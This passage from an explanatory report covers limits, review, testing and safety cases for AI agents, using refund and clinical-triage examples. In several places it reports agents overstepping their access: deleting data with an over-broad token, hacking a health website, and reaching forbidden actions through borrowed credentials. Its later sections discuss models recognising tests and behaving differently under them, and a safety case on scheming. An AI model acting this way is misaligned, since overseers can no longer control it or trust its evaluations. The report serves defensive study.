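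For attacks that spread between companies, Reid and colleagues suggest filtering incoming text, restricting agents to monitored channels, and labelling data with its origin. They also suggest that a model with no power to act should handle outside text first, as with the retailer's customer messages. The retailer can set up some of these defences alone, but origin labels are useful across companies only if the other companies preserve them. The retailer can still limit what its own agent may pay, change or disclose at an outsider's request, whatever its partners do.

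## When harm cannot be undone

In the expected-harm formula, a good chance of recovery lowers the severity of a harmful action. Some actions can't be undone, so backups and fast detection don't reduce the harm. The retailer then has to prevent the action, make sure it could bear the worst result, or do the work without an agent.

### Irreversible, too late or too large

Disclosing private data is the clearest example of irreversible harm. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that cancelling a tool call doesn't remove data that someone has already copied. According to KFF's *What Should Health Care Do About AI’s Lack of Guardrails?* (2026), an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government website containing health care data. The website's owner could fix the weakness, but that would not make any copied patient records private again.

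Death and permanent injury are also irreversible, but irrevocable payments are a less clear case. With money, the size of the loss usually matters more than whether the payment can be reversed. If the refund agent loses $80 of the retailer's own money, the retailer can absorb the loss as it would a theft from a shop. Nagaraj and Lee argue that deployers can't hold a reserve against irreversible harm as banks hold capital against losses, and they include payments that nobody can claw back. But a bank's capital also covers loans that nobody will ever repay.

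Other harm can be repaired, but only for a short time. A clinical-triage agent, which judges how urgently patients need care, might tell a woman having a severe asthma attack to see a doctor within two days. A nurse could correct this advice in seconds, but the correction helps only if it reaches the patient before she stops breathing.

A single loss can also be too large to recover from. Suppose an agent saves the retailer $1 million a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a $60 million loss. The expected loss is $600,000 a year, which is less than the agent saves. But if the retailer has only $20 million, the loss would bankrupt it, and the chance of this happening within ten years is almost 10%.

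Existing recovery tools mostly don't address these cases. Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed offered any form of rollback, and ways of undoing effects outside the system were even rarer. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes automatic snapshots, recommends human approval for irreversible external actions.

### A loss limit that repairs cannot meet

Nagaraj and Lee prove a theorem about irreversible harm (Theorem 1.6) using a model with three kinds of control. Review catches harmful actions, reversibility repairs or limits the damage, and prevention makes some catastrophic actions impossible. The theorem assumes that review and reversibility can reduce ordinary losses but not catastrophic ones.

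The deployer sets a limit on its expected shortfall, which is the average loss over the worst sessions. Suppose it considers the worst 1% of sessions and will accept an average loss of at most B in them. Let θ be the smallest loss that counts as catastrophic, and p the chance of a catastrophe in a session under the worst attack the deployer plans for. Without prevention,

Average loss in the worst 1% of sessions ≥ θ × min(1, p/0.01)

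If the right-hand side is greater than B, no amount of spending on review or reversibility can meet the limit.

In Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative example, a catastrophe is a loss of at least $50,000 (θ), about 0.594% of sessions include one (p), and the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions must not exceed $2,500 (B). Even if review and reversibility eliminated every ordinary loss, 59.4% of those worst sessions would still include a catastrophe, so their average loss would be at least $29,700, almost 12 times the limit. In the simulation, the average was about $148,000 because most catastrophes cost well over $50,000. The cheapest design that met all the limits had to prevent about 99% of the catastrophic harm, even though prevention was the most expensive control per unit.

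A deployer can do this calculation before building anything. With these values for θ and B, the limit cannot be met if more than one session in 2,000 could end in catastrophe. Estimating the probability is the hard part, as it is with the expected-harm formula.

Their second result concerns controls that operate while the agent is running. If catastrophic actions occur at an average rate Λ, the chance of at least one in a period of length T is

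1 − e^(−ΛT)

If an agent causes a catastrophe on average once every 1,000 days, the chance of one within a year is about 31%. Adding monitors, checking more often or making the alarms more sensitive doesn't change that chance. Removing half of the agent's opportunities to take the catastrophic action lowers it to about 17%.

This result assumes that the action takes effect instantly and that nothing done while the agent is running changes Λ. A monitor then detects the action only when it is too late to stop it. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a trading company that rejects oversized orders before they reach the market, because monitoring can't undo a completed trade.

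### What happens if review comes first

Both results depend heavily on their assumptions. If review can't affect catastrophes, more review won't prevent them. Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of the second result couldn't have contradicted it, because they programmed the catastrophes to occur independently of the monitoring. The results are still useful because they give deployers a reason to check whether anything can stop an action between the agent's request and its effect.

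In an earlier simulation in the same work, review covered the most suspicious actions, up to a fixed capacity, and blocked 90% of the harmful ones it covered. Reversibility still had no effect on catastrophes, but review made them less common. Even at its best, review let through about 660 catastrophes per million sessions, and the retailer has a million sessions every 100 days.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks a share q of catastrophic actions, the minimum in Theorem 1.6 is multiplied by 1 − q. We can apply this to their example to calculate how large q would have to be.

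| Share of catastrophic actions blocked | Minimum average loss in the worst 1% of sessions | Average using the simulated catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $29,700 | $148,000 |
| 13.6%, as with the paid testers of Anthropic's coding agent | $25,700 | $127,900 |
| 89%, as with Anthropic's automatic check | $3,300 | $16,300 |
| 90% | $3,000 | $14,800 |
| 99% | $300 | $1,500 |

The testers and the automatic check were looking for dangerous computer commands, so their results may not carry over to payments. But even a 90% success rate is too low to meet the $2,500 limit. With the simulated catastrophes, review would have to block more than 98%.

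In discussing the second result, Nagaraj and Lee also count settlement delays, confirmation steps and staged commitments as prevention, because these change how the action works. Their claim that only prevention helps is therefore compatible with requiring a person's approval before a payment. The theorem rules out relying on controls that act after the payment has gone.

A delay helps only if it is longer than the time needed to notice the problem and stop the action. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a trading agent whose borrowing drifts towards its limit and reaches it in 20 seconds. Monitoring every tenth of a second detects the problem in about 3.5 seconds on average, but with monitoring every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes.

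### Options for the refund agent

Customers often ask where a parcel is going, so the retailer might want the refund agent to answer instead of sending only fixed templates. The danger is again that a customer's former partner may be able to read her email.

| Option | How it would work | What someone must predict | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the action | No email from the agent can contain an address | Everything that could reveal where she lives | A courier's tracking link shows the address |
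| Delay it | The email waits until the customer confirms by text message | Which phone number only she controls | Her former partner can read her messages |
| Require approval | An employee reads the email before it leaves | What the employee must know to spot the danger | Nothing in her record mentions the former partner |
| Restrict its scale | The agent can send only one address per session | How many wrong disclosures would be tolerable | One is enough to put her in danger |
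| Don't use the agent | An employee answers questions about addresses | Whether employees would make fewer mistakes | The employee sends the same reply |

Removing the action is probably best here, since the customer can look up the address in her account. But if anyone with access to her mailbox can reset her password, the account has the same weakness as the email.

Whether approval prevents the harm depends on what the reviewer knows. An experienced employee could read the email carefully and still approve it, because only the customer knows who else uses the mailbox. Asking her is therefore better than asking a manager, as long as the question isn't sent to that mailbox.

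Restricting scale works much better for money. If the agent for trade customers can make irrevocable payments, the retailer can cap the daily total at an amount it could afford to lose. Nagaraj and Lee suggest sending larger irrevocable transfers through a separate process that has its own authorisation and doesn't involve the agent. The retailer still has to predict how much it could afford to lose in a day.

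### Options for a clinical-triage agent

A triage agent can do irreversible harm by failing to send someone to hospital, in which case there may be no dangerous command to block. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on 60 written cases. It varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms, producing 960 responses. Three physicians had decided how urgent each case was.

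In cases that were clearly emergencies, 33 of 64 responses (52%) recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. These cases covered only two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors involved asthma. One explanation included an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, followed by an argument that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. The model made no such errors in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

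Newer models have done better in a different test, which used questions about breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was less urgent than necessary in 4.7% of all its responses and in four of 50 high-risk ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in eight of 50 high-risk responses, and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. Error rates depend on the model and the cases, so before using a model, a hospital needs to test that version on patients like its own.

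An agent limited to approved recommendations can still be dangerous. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) tested a model restricted to ten actions, from watching and waiting to calling an ambulance. The model still underestimated urgent cases. Every action on the list was right for some patients, so the list couldn't stop the model from choosing the wrong one for a particular patient.

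A stricter limit would let the agent raise a patient's priority but never lower it or send anyone home. The hospital would have to predict how many extra patients this would move forward, because if there are too many, the sickest patient waits longer even though nobody lowered her priority. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, the model overestimated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases, though it sent none of those patients to the emergency department.

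Delaying a decision can do the same harm as getting it wrong. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, describes how the French army surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey introduced fast ambulances in the 1790s, which cut the time wounded soldiers waited to be collected from 24 to 36 hours to about one hour. Operating immediately, instead of waiting a week as his colleagues advised, reduced deaths from more than 90% to less than 25%. A hospital that holds an agent's recommendations for review must therefore know how long each kind of patient can safely wait, and what the patient should do in the meantime.

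Nagaraj and Lee recommend requiring a human to sign off on the most urgent triage cases. This would catch some harmful advice, but the hospital must also decide who identifies those cases. If the agent does, an asthma patient it wrongly labels as non-urgent will never reach the clinician. To catch such errors, either a clinician must sign off when the agent recommends waiting, which is when sign-off is needed most, or a nurse must screen every patient separately. Both options require enough clinicians, and a clinician who sees the agent's reassuring explanation before assessing the patient may be less likely to disagree.

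*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides clinical systems into five levels of autonomy, A0 to A4. At A2, the system can prepare an action, but a person must give informed approval in each case before it goes ahead. At A3, the system can act within set limits without such approval. Liu and Liu don't treat greater autonomy as a goal, and they propose withholding or suspending actions when the conditions that make them safe no longer hold. A hospital could apply this by stopping the agent from recommending home care whenever too few clinicians are available to check it.

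Clinicians don't yet have an agreed standard for how much review is enough. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that oversight is most meaningful before a serious or irreversible action, rather than as a nominal final check. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing frameworks don't clearly define how oversight should change as AI systems become more autonomous.

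Utah has restricted the scale of a related service, a pilot programme that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The system then works alone unless its rules require a clinician. Utah waived legal requirements to allow this, and the federal drug regulator signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

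The programme's designers had to predict which medicines were safe enough to include. A medicine that is safe for most people may harm someone whose kidneys have got worse since the last prescription. Reviewing a renewal afterwards could help the next patient but might come too late for one who has already taken the medicine.

The early results also can't rule out rare harm. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Doctronic reported 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Even if 600 renewals caused no harm, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as one in 200. Limiting the number of patients keeps the total harm down while evidence accumulates, but it doesn't protect a patient who receives the wrong medicine.

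### Mixed controls in security and defence

Some designs for high-stakes agents combine these options. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent that responds to attacks on computer networks. On its own, the agent can take only measures the system classes as reversible, such as isolating an email or ending a live session. A person must authorise permanent changes, such as wiping data. The agent must also write a script to reverse each measure it proposes, and the system tests the measure on a simulated copy of the network before using it.

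The simulation is meant to catch mistakes such as cutting off the only working server that translates web addresses. To catch them, it needs an accurate copy of the network, including systems the security team may have forgotten. Even a reversible measure could do serious harm if it disconnected a server that a hospital needed during an operation.

Small actions can also add up to something irreversible. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 to 1, and the agent must pause for human authorisation once its total reaches a limit set by the commander. In a hypothetical surveillance mission, each of eight drones has a budget of 5, and the group shares a budget of 25. Without the shared budget, the individual budgets would allow a total of 40.

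The budget depends on someone scoring each action correctly in advance. It also works poorly when a single action can do grave harm. If destroying a target scored 1, a drone with a budget of 5 could destroy five targets before it had to pause. An agent that could use force would need a separate rule requiring authorisation before each strike. Budgets make more sense for actions that are minor individually, such as a series of replies from the refund agent that reveal a customer's town, then her street, then when she is at home.

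### The cost of withholding an agent

Refusing to deploy an agent can also cause irreversible harm. Without an agent, someone who can't reach a doctor may not get medicine, and a slow response to a cyberattack may give the attacker time to copy more data. Wildavsky's objection to demanding proof of safety in advance applies here, because waiting harms the people an agent would have helped.

People and older software also make mistakes, so keeping the existing system isn't automatically the cautious choice. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that even trained nurses may misclassify a substantial minority of patients. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the online symptom checker of Britain's NHS 111 advice service missed one of five emergencies, a sudden eye condition that can cause blindness. It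 recommended a call with a nurse, while ChatGPT and Gemini recommended the emergency department. One case can't show whether the chatbots are safer overall.

Suppose 1,000 people with emergencies call an advice line each year. One hundred give up before a nurse answers and don't go to hospital. The nurses underestimate 45 of the other 900 cases (5%), so 145 people don't get emergency care. If an agent answered every call and missed 8% of the emergencies, 80 people would go without that care. A rule that banned any agent capable of irreversible harm would therefore leave 65 more people without emergency care each year.

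The comparison also shows why monitoring still matters when harm is irreversible. If a faulty update made the agent miss half of all emergencies for one month, it would fail about 115 people that year, still fewer than 145. If nobody noticed for two months, the number would rise to 150. Monitoring can't help the first patients who receive bad advice, but it can protect later ones and may determine whether the agent does more good than harm.

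This reasoning depends on a fair test of the agent and the existing service on the same kinds of cases. Even then, the agent may harm people who would not have been harmed without it. Averages are also a poor guide when one failure could destroy the organisation or kill many people at once. But requiring deployers to predict every possible failure would also rule out the nurses' advice line.

### Questions for deciding whether limits are enough

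A deployer can work through these questions for each of the agent's powers:

1. **What is the worst result if the agent acts wrongly or fails to act?** Include harm to customers, patients and strangers, and combinations of actions that are each harmless.
2. **Can someone repair that result before it does serious harm?** Compare the time needed to notice and repair the mistake with the time before the harm becomes permanent. If repair is impossible or too slow, go to question 4.
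3. **Could everyone affected bear the largest total loss from one fault?** Count every copy of the agent that could fail together. If they could, enforced limits and tested recovery are enough for this power. If not, lower the caps and ask again, or continue if no useful cap is low enough.
4. **Can the deployer remove the power?** Look for other ways the agent could cause the same harm. If the agent can do its job without the power, remove it.
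5. **Can a delay or a competent person stop the action before it takes effect?** The reviewer needs the right information and enough time, and the wait mustn't cause comparable harm. If no such check is possible, go to question 7.
6. **How many dangerous actions would the check miss in a year?** Multiply the expected number of dangerous actions by the share that the check misses under a realistic workload. Someone with the authority to accept that harm should see the number.
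7. **Would the remaining harm be clearly less than the harm without the agent?** Test both on similar cases, and include a fault that affects every copy until someone notices. If the evidence can't support a yes, or if a single failure would be intolerable, don't give the agent this power.

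## Testing the controls and showing that they hold

The retailer's answers to these questions depend on its limits, backups and stop button working. To find out whether they do, it has to try each of them before it needs them. It can do this itself, but an outside auditor is less likely to test only the cases the designers had in mind.

### Attempting forbidden actions

The auditor can start by using the agent's own token to request things the agent mustn't do, such as paying a $101 refund or reading another customer's order. A short script can send these requests straight to the payment and order services. If the auditor asked the model to send them instead, it might decline because of its training, and the auditor wouldn't learn whether the services would have blocked the requests.

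Jarmak recommends testing that the services allow permitted actions as well as refuse forbidden ones. A $101 refund could fail because the payment service has crashed rather than because the refund exceeds the limit, so the auditor must also check that an $80 refund for the current customer goes through. If a manager approves one $300 refund, that refund should succeed. The auditor should then try to reuse the approval for a second refund and for a deletion, and the services should refuse both.

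An agent may also carry out a forbidden action indirectly. Jarmak describes an agent that can't delete a backup itself but could take on an administrator's role, find a stored password or ask a program with wider access to do it. The auditor needs to look for credentials in everything the agent can read, since the agent at PocketOS found its token in an unrelated file.

### Causing failures on purpose

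Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how the system recovers. For refunds, a script can crash the retailer's software at five moments: before the request goes out, between the request and the payment, between the payment and the reply, between the reply and the log entry, and after the log entry. The customer should end up with exactly one refund once the software restarts, regardless of when it crashed.

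Such a test can easily produce a false pass. If the crash comes a moment too late, the software finishes its work normally, so Jarmak treats the trial as invalid. The script also mustn't give the restarted software any information about what happened, because it would get none in a real crash. The auditor can also test a version without request identifiers, which should pay twice if it crashes after the payment. If it pays only once, the test isn't creating the fault.

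One successful restart is weak evidence that a program will recover reliably. In Jarmak's demonstration, a program crashed partway through a task, recovered, and passed all 13 checks, but Jarmak concludes only that it recovered from that crash in that configuration. Recovery may take longer after later crashes as unfinished work builds up, so the auditor should cause several crashes in a row and time each recovery.

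*The Agentic Governance Gap* recommends drills that measure how long people take to stop a misbehaving agent, because some kill switches are documented but have never been used under realistic conditions.

| Test | What the auditor does | The refund agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | Uses the agent's token to request a $101 refund, another customer's order, a deletion and an email to an unlisted address | The services refuse all four, and an $80 refund for the current customer succeeds |
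| Total cap | Requests 300 refunds of $100 at the same moment, for 300 test customers | The payment service accepts exactly 200 |
| Crashes | Crashes the refund software 20 times at each of the five moments | All 100 test orders have exactly one refund |
| Restoring | Deletes 40,000 records from a copy of the database | Employees restore them within four hours and lose at most the last hour of changes |
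| Stopping | Adds mistaken refunds to the queue, for test accounts, without warning employees | Someone pauses the queue within 20 minutes of the first one, and the log shows every unfinished case |

The retailer should choose these criteria before the tests, based on the harm it wants to avoid. The 20-minute limit comes from the queue, because the retailer can cancel a refund at no cost while it is still there. The four-hour limit might come from the time the last deliveries leave the warehouse.

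A pass applies only to the configuration the auditor tested, so the retailer should repeat the tests after any change of model, tool or permission. A new model shouldn't affect the $100 ceiling, but employees may take longer to notice its mistakes. A new tool may add another way to give away money. Outside companies can also change what a token allows without telling the retailer. The forbidden-action script takes only minutes, so the retailer could run it every night. The drills for restoring and stopping take employees' time, so the retailer might hold them once a quarter as well as after each change.

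### Starting from an unacceptable loss

These tests mostly check one control at a time. Reverse stress testing, a method from banking, looks for combinations of failures. The bank starts from a loss and looks for scenarios that could cause it, whereas in an ordinary stress test it imagines a scenario and calculates the loss, as *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) explains. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) quotes the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, as saying that reverse stress tests "uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks".

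Suppose the retailer couldn't accept losing $1 million to mistaken refunds in one day, and its daily cap is $200,000. The auditor asks what would have to happen for the retailer to lose that much despite the cap. Someone would have to raise the cap, the agent would have to pay 10,000 mistaken refunds of $100 each, and hours would have to pass before anyone could stop it.

A product recall could cause all three. Genuine refunds reach the cap, so a manager raises the hourly and daily caps tenfold. Thousands of customers ask whether their lamp is part of the recall, and the agent treats each question as a claim. The employees who usually sample the queue are busy answering recall calls. At 1,000 mistaken refunds an hour, the retailer loses $1 million in ten hours.

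A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) might already have listed the misread question as a failure and the cap as its safeguard. But an analyst who considered each failure separately could easily miss that a recall both makes this misreading more likely and gives a manager a reason to raise the cap. The retailer could fix this by raising the cap only for refunds on the recalled product and having the increase expire after two hours.

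Jarmak describes a related method developed for distributed databases. It starts from a good outcome, lists the events that support it and looks for faults that would remove that support. The retailer's customer records survive as long as the database or one backup does. The backup service protects each copy for 30 days. Suppose it then deletes the copy. If new backups have been failing unnoticed for a month, no good copy is left, and any records deleted from the database are lost permanently. The quarterly restore drill could miss this, so the retailer needs to try restoring a recent backup at least every few weeks.

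The auditor can search more systematically by switching off controls in a test copy of the system. Ten controls form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, few enough for software to try them all. This won't reveal a loss that nobody thought to measure. It also won't show how likely the controls in each combination are to fail together, so the retailer still has to judge which combinations are plausible enough to fix.

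### What 30,000 clean sessions prove

The retailer may also want to know how often the agent itself fails. Suppose it tests n independent sessions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 30,000 sessions, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. At any higher rate, that many sessions would have produced no failures less than 5% of the time. If one session had failed, the bound would have risen to about 1 in 6,300.

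A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 100 failures in a million sessions, or about one a day at this retailer. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the retailer would need 3 million sessions without a failure, which would take 300 days at its normal volume.

Whether 100 failures are acceptable depends on how much harm the agent's limits allow each one to do. If a failure can cause at most $200 in mistaken refunds, 100 failures cost at most $20,000. But if each failure reveals a customer's address to someone dangerous, 30,000 sessions without a failure are far too few.

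The retailer can check the $100 ceiling with much less testing, because ordinary software compares each refund with a fixed number. An engineer can read the rule and test amounts just below and above $100. More complicated controls need more trials. The 100 crashes in the table, for example, are only enough evidence for a failure rate below about 3% for that mix of crashes.

### How real use differs from the test

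The 3/n bound assumes that someone would notice every failure. If reviewers spot only half of them, the bound doubles to about 1 in 5,000.

It also assumes that the sessions are independent. If the retailer runs 300 scripts 100 times each, and failures depend entirely on the script, it has only 300 independent tests and the bound is 1%. The retailer could instead collect 30,000 real sessions in three days, but a faulty update might affect every session on the same day. For that kind of fault, it has only three observations, too few to rule out a fault that occurs on 60% of days. It would need about 300 days without such a fault to show that they occur on less than 1% of days.

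Conditions also change after the test. Sessions from a quiet February may not represent those during a product recall or the weeks before Christmas, and a new model makes the old results much less relevant.

A test with no failures among ordinary customers can't set an upper limit on the failure rate under attack, because attackers don't choose their messages at random. If an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working on each attempt, an attacker who tries it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who finds wording that works reliably can use it every time.

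A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model in the study scored higher than its older ones.

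Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show that models can recognise tests, but not that they do so unprompted or act differently as a result. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, provides some evidence about behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the other hazardous episodes. If a model always suspected a test during testing and never in real use, a difference that large would make it look much safer than it was.

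But suspicion didn't consistently change what models did in the *SayDo* tests. In one episode, a model noted in its reasoning that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct. It then concluded that it was probably expected to pour a liquid, and poured it.

Experiments that alter a model's reasoning have also given mixed results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test increased its covert behaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another study in which similar changes had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers. The same paper cites evidence that what models learn about tests in training may make them act more safely even when their reasoning never mentions a test. The retailer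 therefore can't rule out the problem by reading the agent's reasoning.

A deployer can reduce the problem of models recognising tests by auditing a sample of real sessions, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. It can also rely more on controls that it can test without the model. For example, whether a payment service rejects a $101 refund doesn't depend on whether the model recognises a test.

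### Making a safety case

The retailer may have to convince its board or an insurer that these results justify using the agent. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A good safety case also lists the doubts that could defeat the argument.

| Part | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | From January to March, with its current model, tools and permissions, the agent won't pay out more than $200,000 in any day |
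| Argument | The agent can give away money only through the payment service, which enforces the daily cap whatever the model requests |
| Evidence | A list of everything the agent's credentials allow, the results of the cap test and the nightly forbidden-action tests |
| Doubts | A manager could raise the cap, and a new tool could give the agent another way to give away money |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes demonstrative arguments, which are deductive arguments that layers of protection together meet the safety criteria. The retailer's argument is demonstrative, so it doesn't depend on how often the model makes mistakes. The retailer could answer the first doubt by having the payment service reject any increase during those three months, and the second by requiring a new safety case before adding a tool. The current case covers only money,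 so a claim that the agent will never reveal an address would need its own argument. Because that harm can't be undone, the claim would also need evidence that the controls prevent it.

Claims about probability are harder to support. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety case for a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They claim that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm includes any death or a loss above $10 million. Of that 1 in 10,000, they allow 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues aims the company doesn't share.

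Testing alone couldn't support this claim. Each trial would be a three-month deployment, so 30,000 clean trials would take one company 7,500 years. The company would have to combine shorter tests with an argument about why its safeguards work.

Barrett and colleagues list 18 doubts about their own draft, including that the 1 in 10,000 target was not derived from anything, that the agent might act faster than people can respond, and that one weakness could defeat several safeguards at once. Several of these doubts remain open, so the team presents the draft as a reason to fund more work, not as proof that the agent is ready to deploy.

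A common criticism of safety cases is that developers write their own and have reasons to reach a favourable conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining a case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In it, DeepMind argued that a model would need both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked those abilities.

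The reviewers replied that severe harm doesn't require stealth. In 2012, faulty software released by the trading company Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the company lost over $460 million. The reviewers also found that the case didn't define "severe harm" or specify whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory. They could make these criticisms only because Google DeepMind had published the case, and they want other developers to publish theirs.

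A safety case can also look coherent when nobody understands it, especially if AI wrote much of it under time pressure. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the person who approves a deployment should have to explain the argument, use it to make predictions and challenge it. The retailer's manager, for example, should be able to predict what would happen if the software that adds up refunds failed. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests of this understanding but haven't tried them yet.

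### What current rules require

None of the main official texts in the EU, Singapore and the United States requires a company to predict every way an AI agent could fail. The EU's AI Act comes closest. For high-risk systems, its *Article 9* requires companies to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Recital 65* explains that these include risks from misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour" and from the system's interaction with its environment.

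The company that provides the system must reduce these risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, and test the system against thresholds it has set in advance. It must also use data from real use to look for risks missing from its first list. A company can't avoid responsibility simply because it failed to think of a risk. Now that the PocketOS deletion is public, for example, a company would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger of a token with excessive permissions.

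The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under *Article 14*, people must be able to override or reverse a system's output and halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. This doesn't require every effect to be reversible. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they work and keep logs for at least six months.

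As of December 2026, the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. On 8 July 2026, the EU signed a regulation amending the Act, according to its legal database, EUR-Lex (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July and postponed most of these duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

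The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management, so companies still have little official guidance on showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage but not ordinary refunds, so these duties would probably apply to the hospital's agent but not the retailer's.

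Singapore's framework for agentic AI and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are both voluntary. Singapore's framework says that companies can't anticipate every risk, and NIST's says that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive because no organisation can eliminate every failure. NIST began a separate initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. Neither framework sets a maximum failure rate for agents, and nor does the AI Act, so companies have to choose their own and be ready to defend it.
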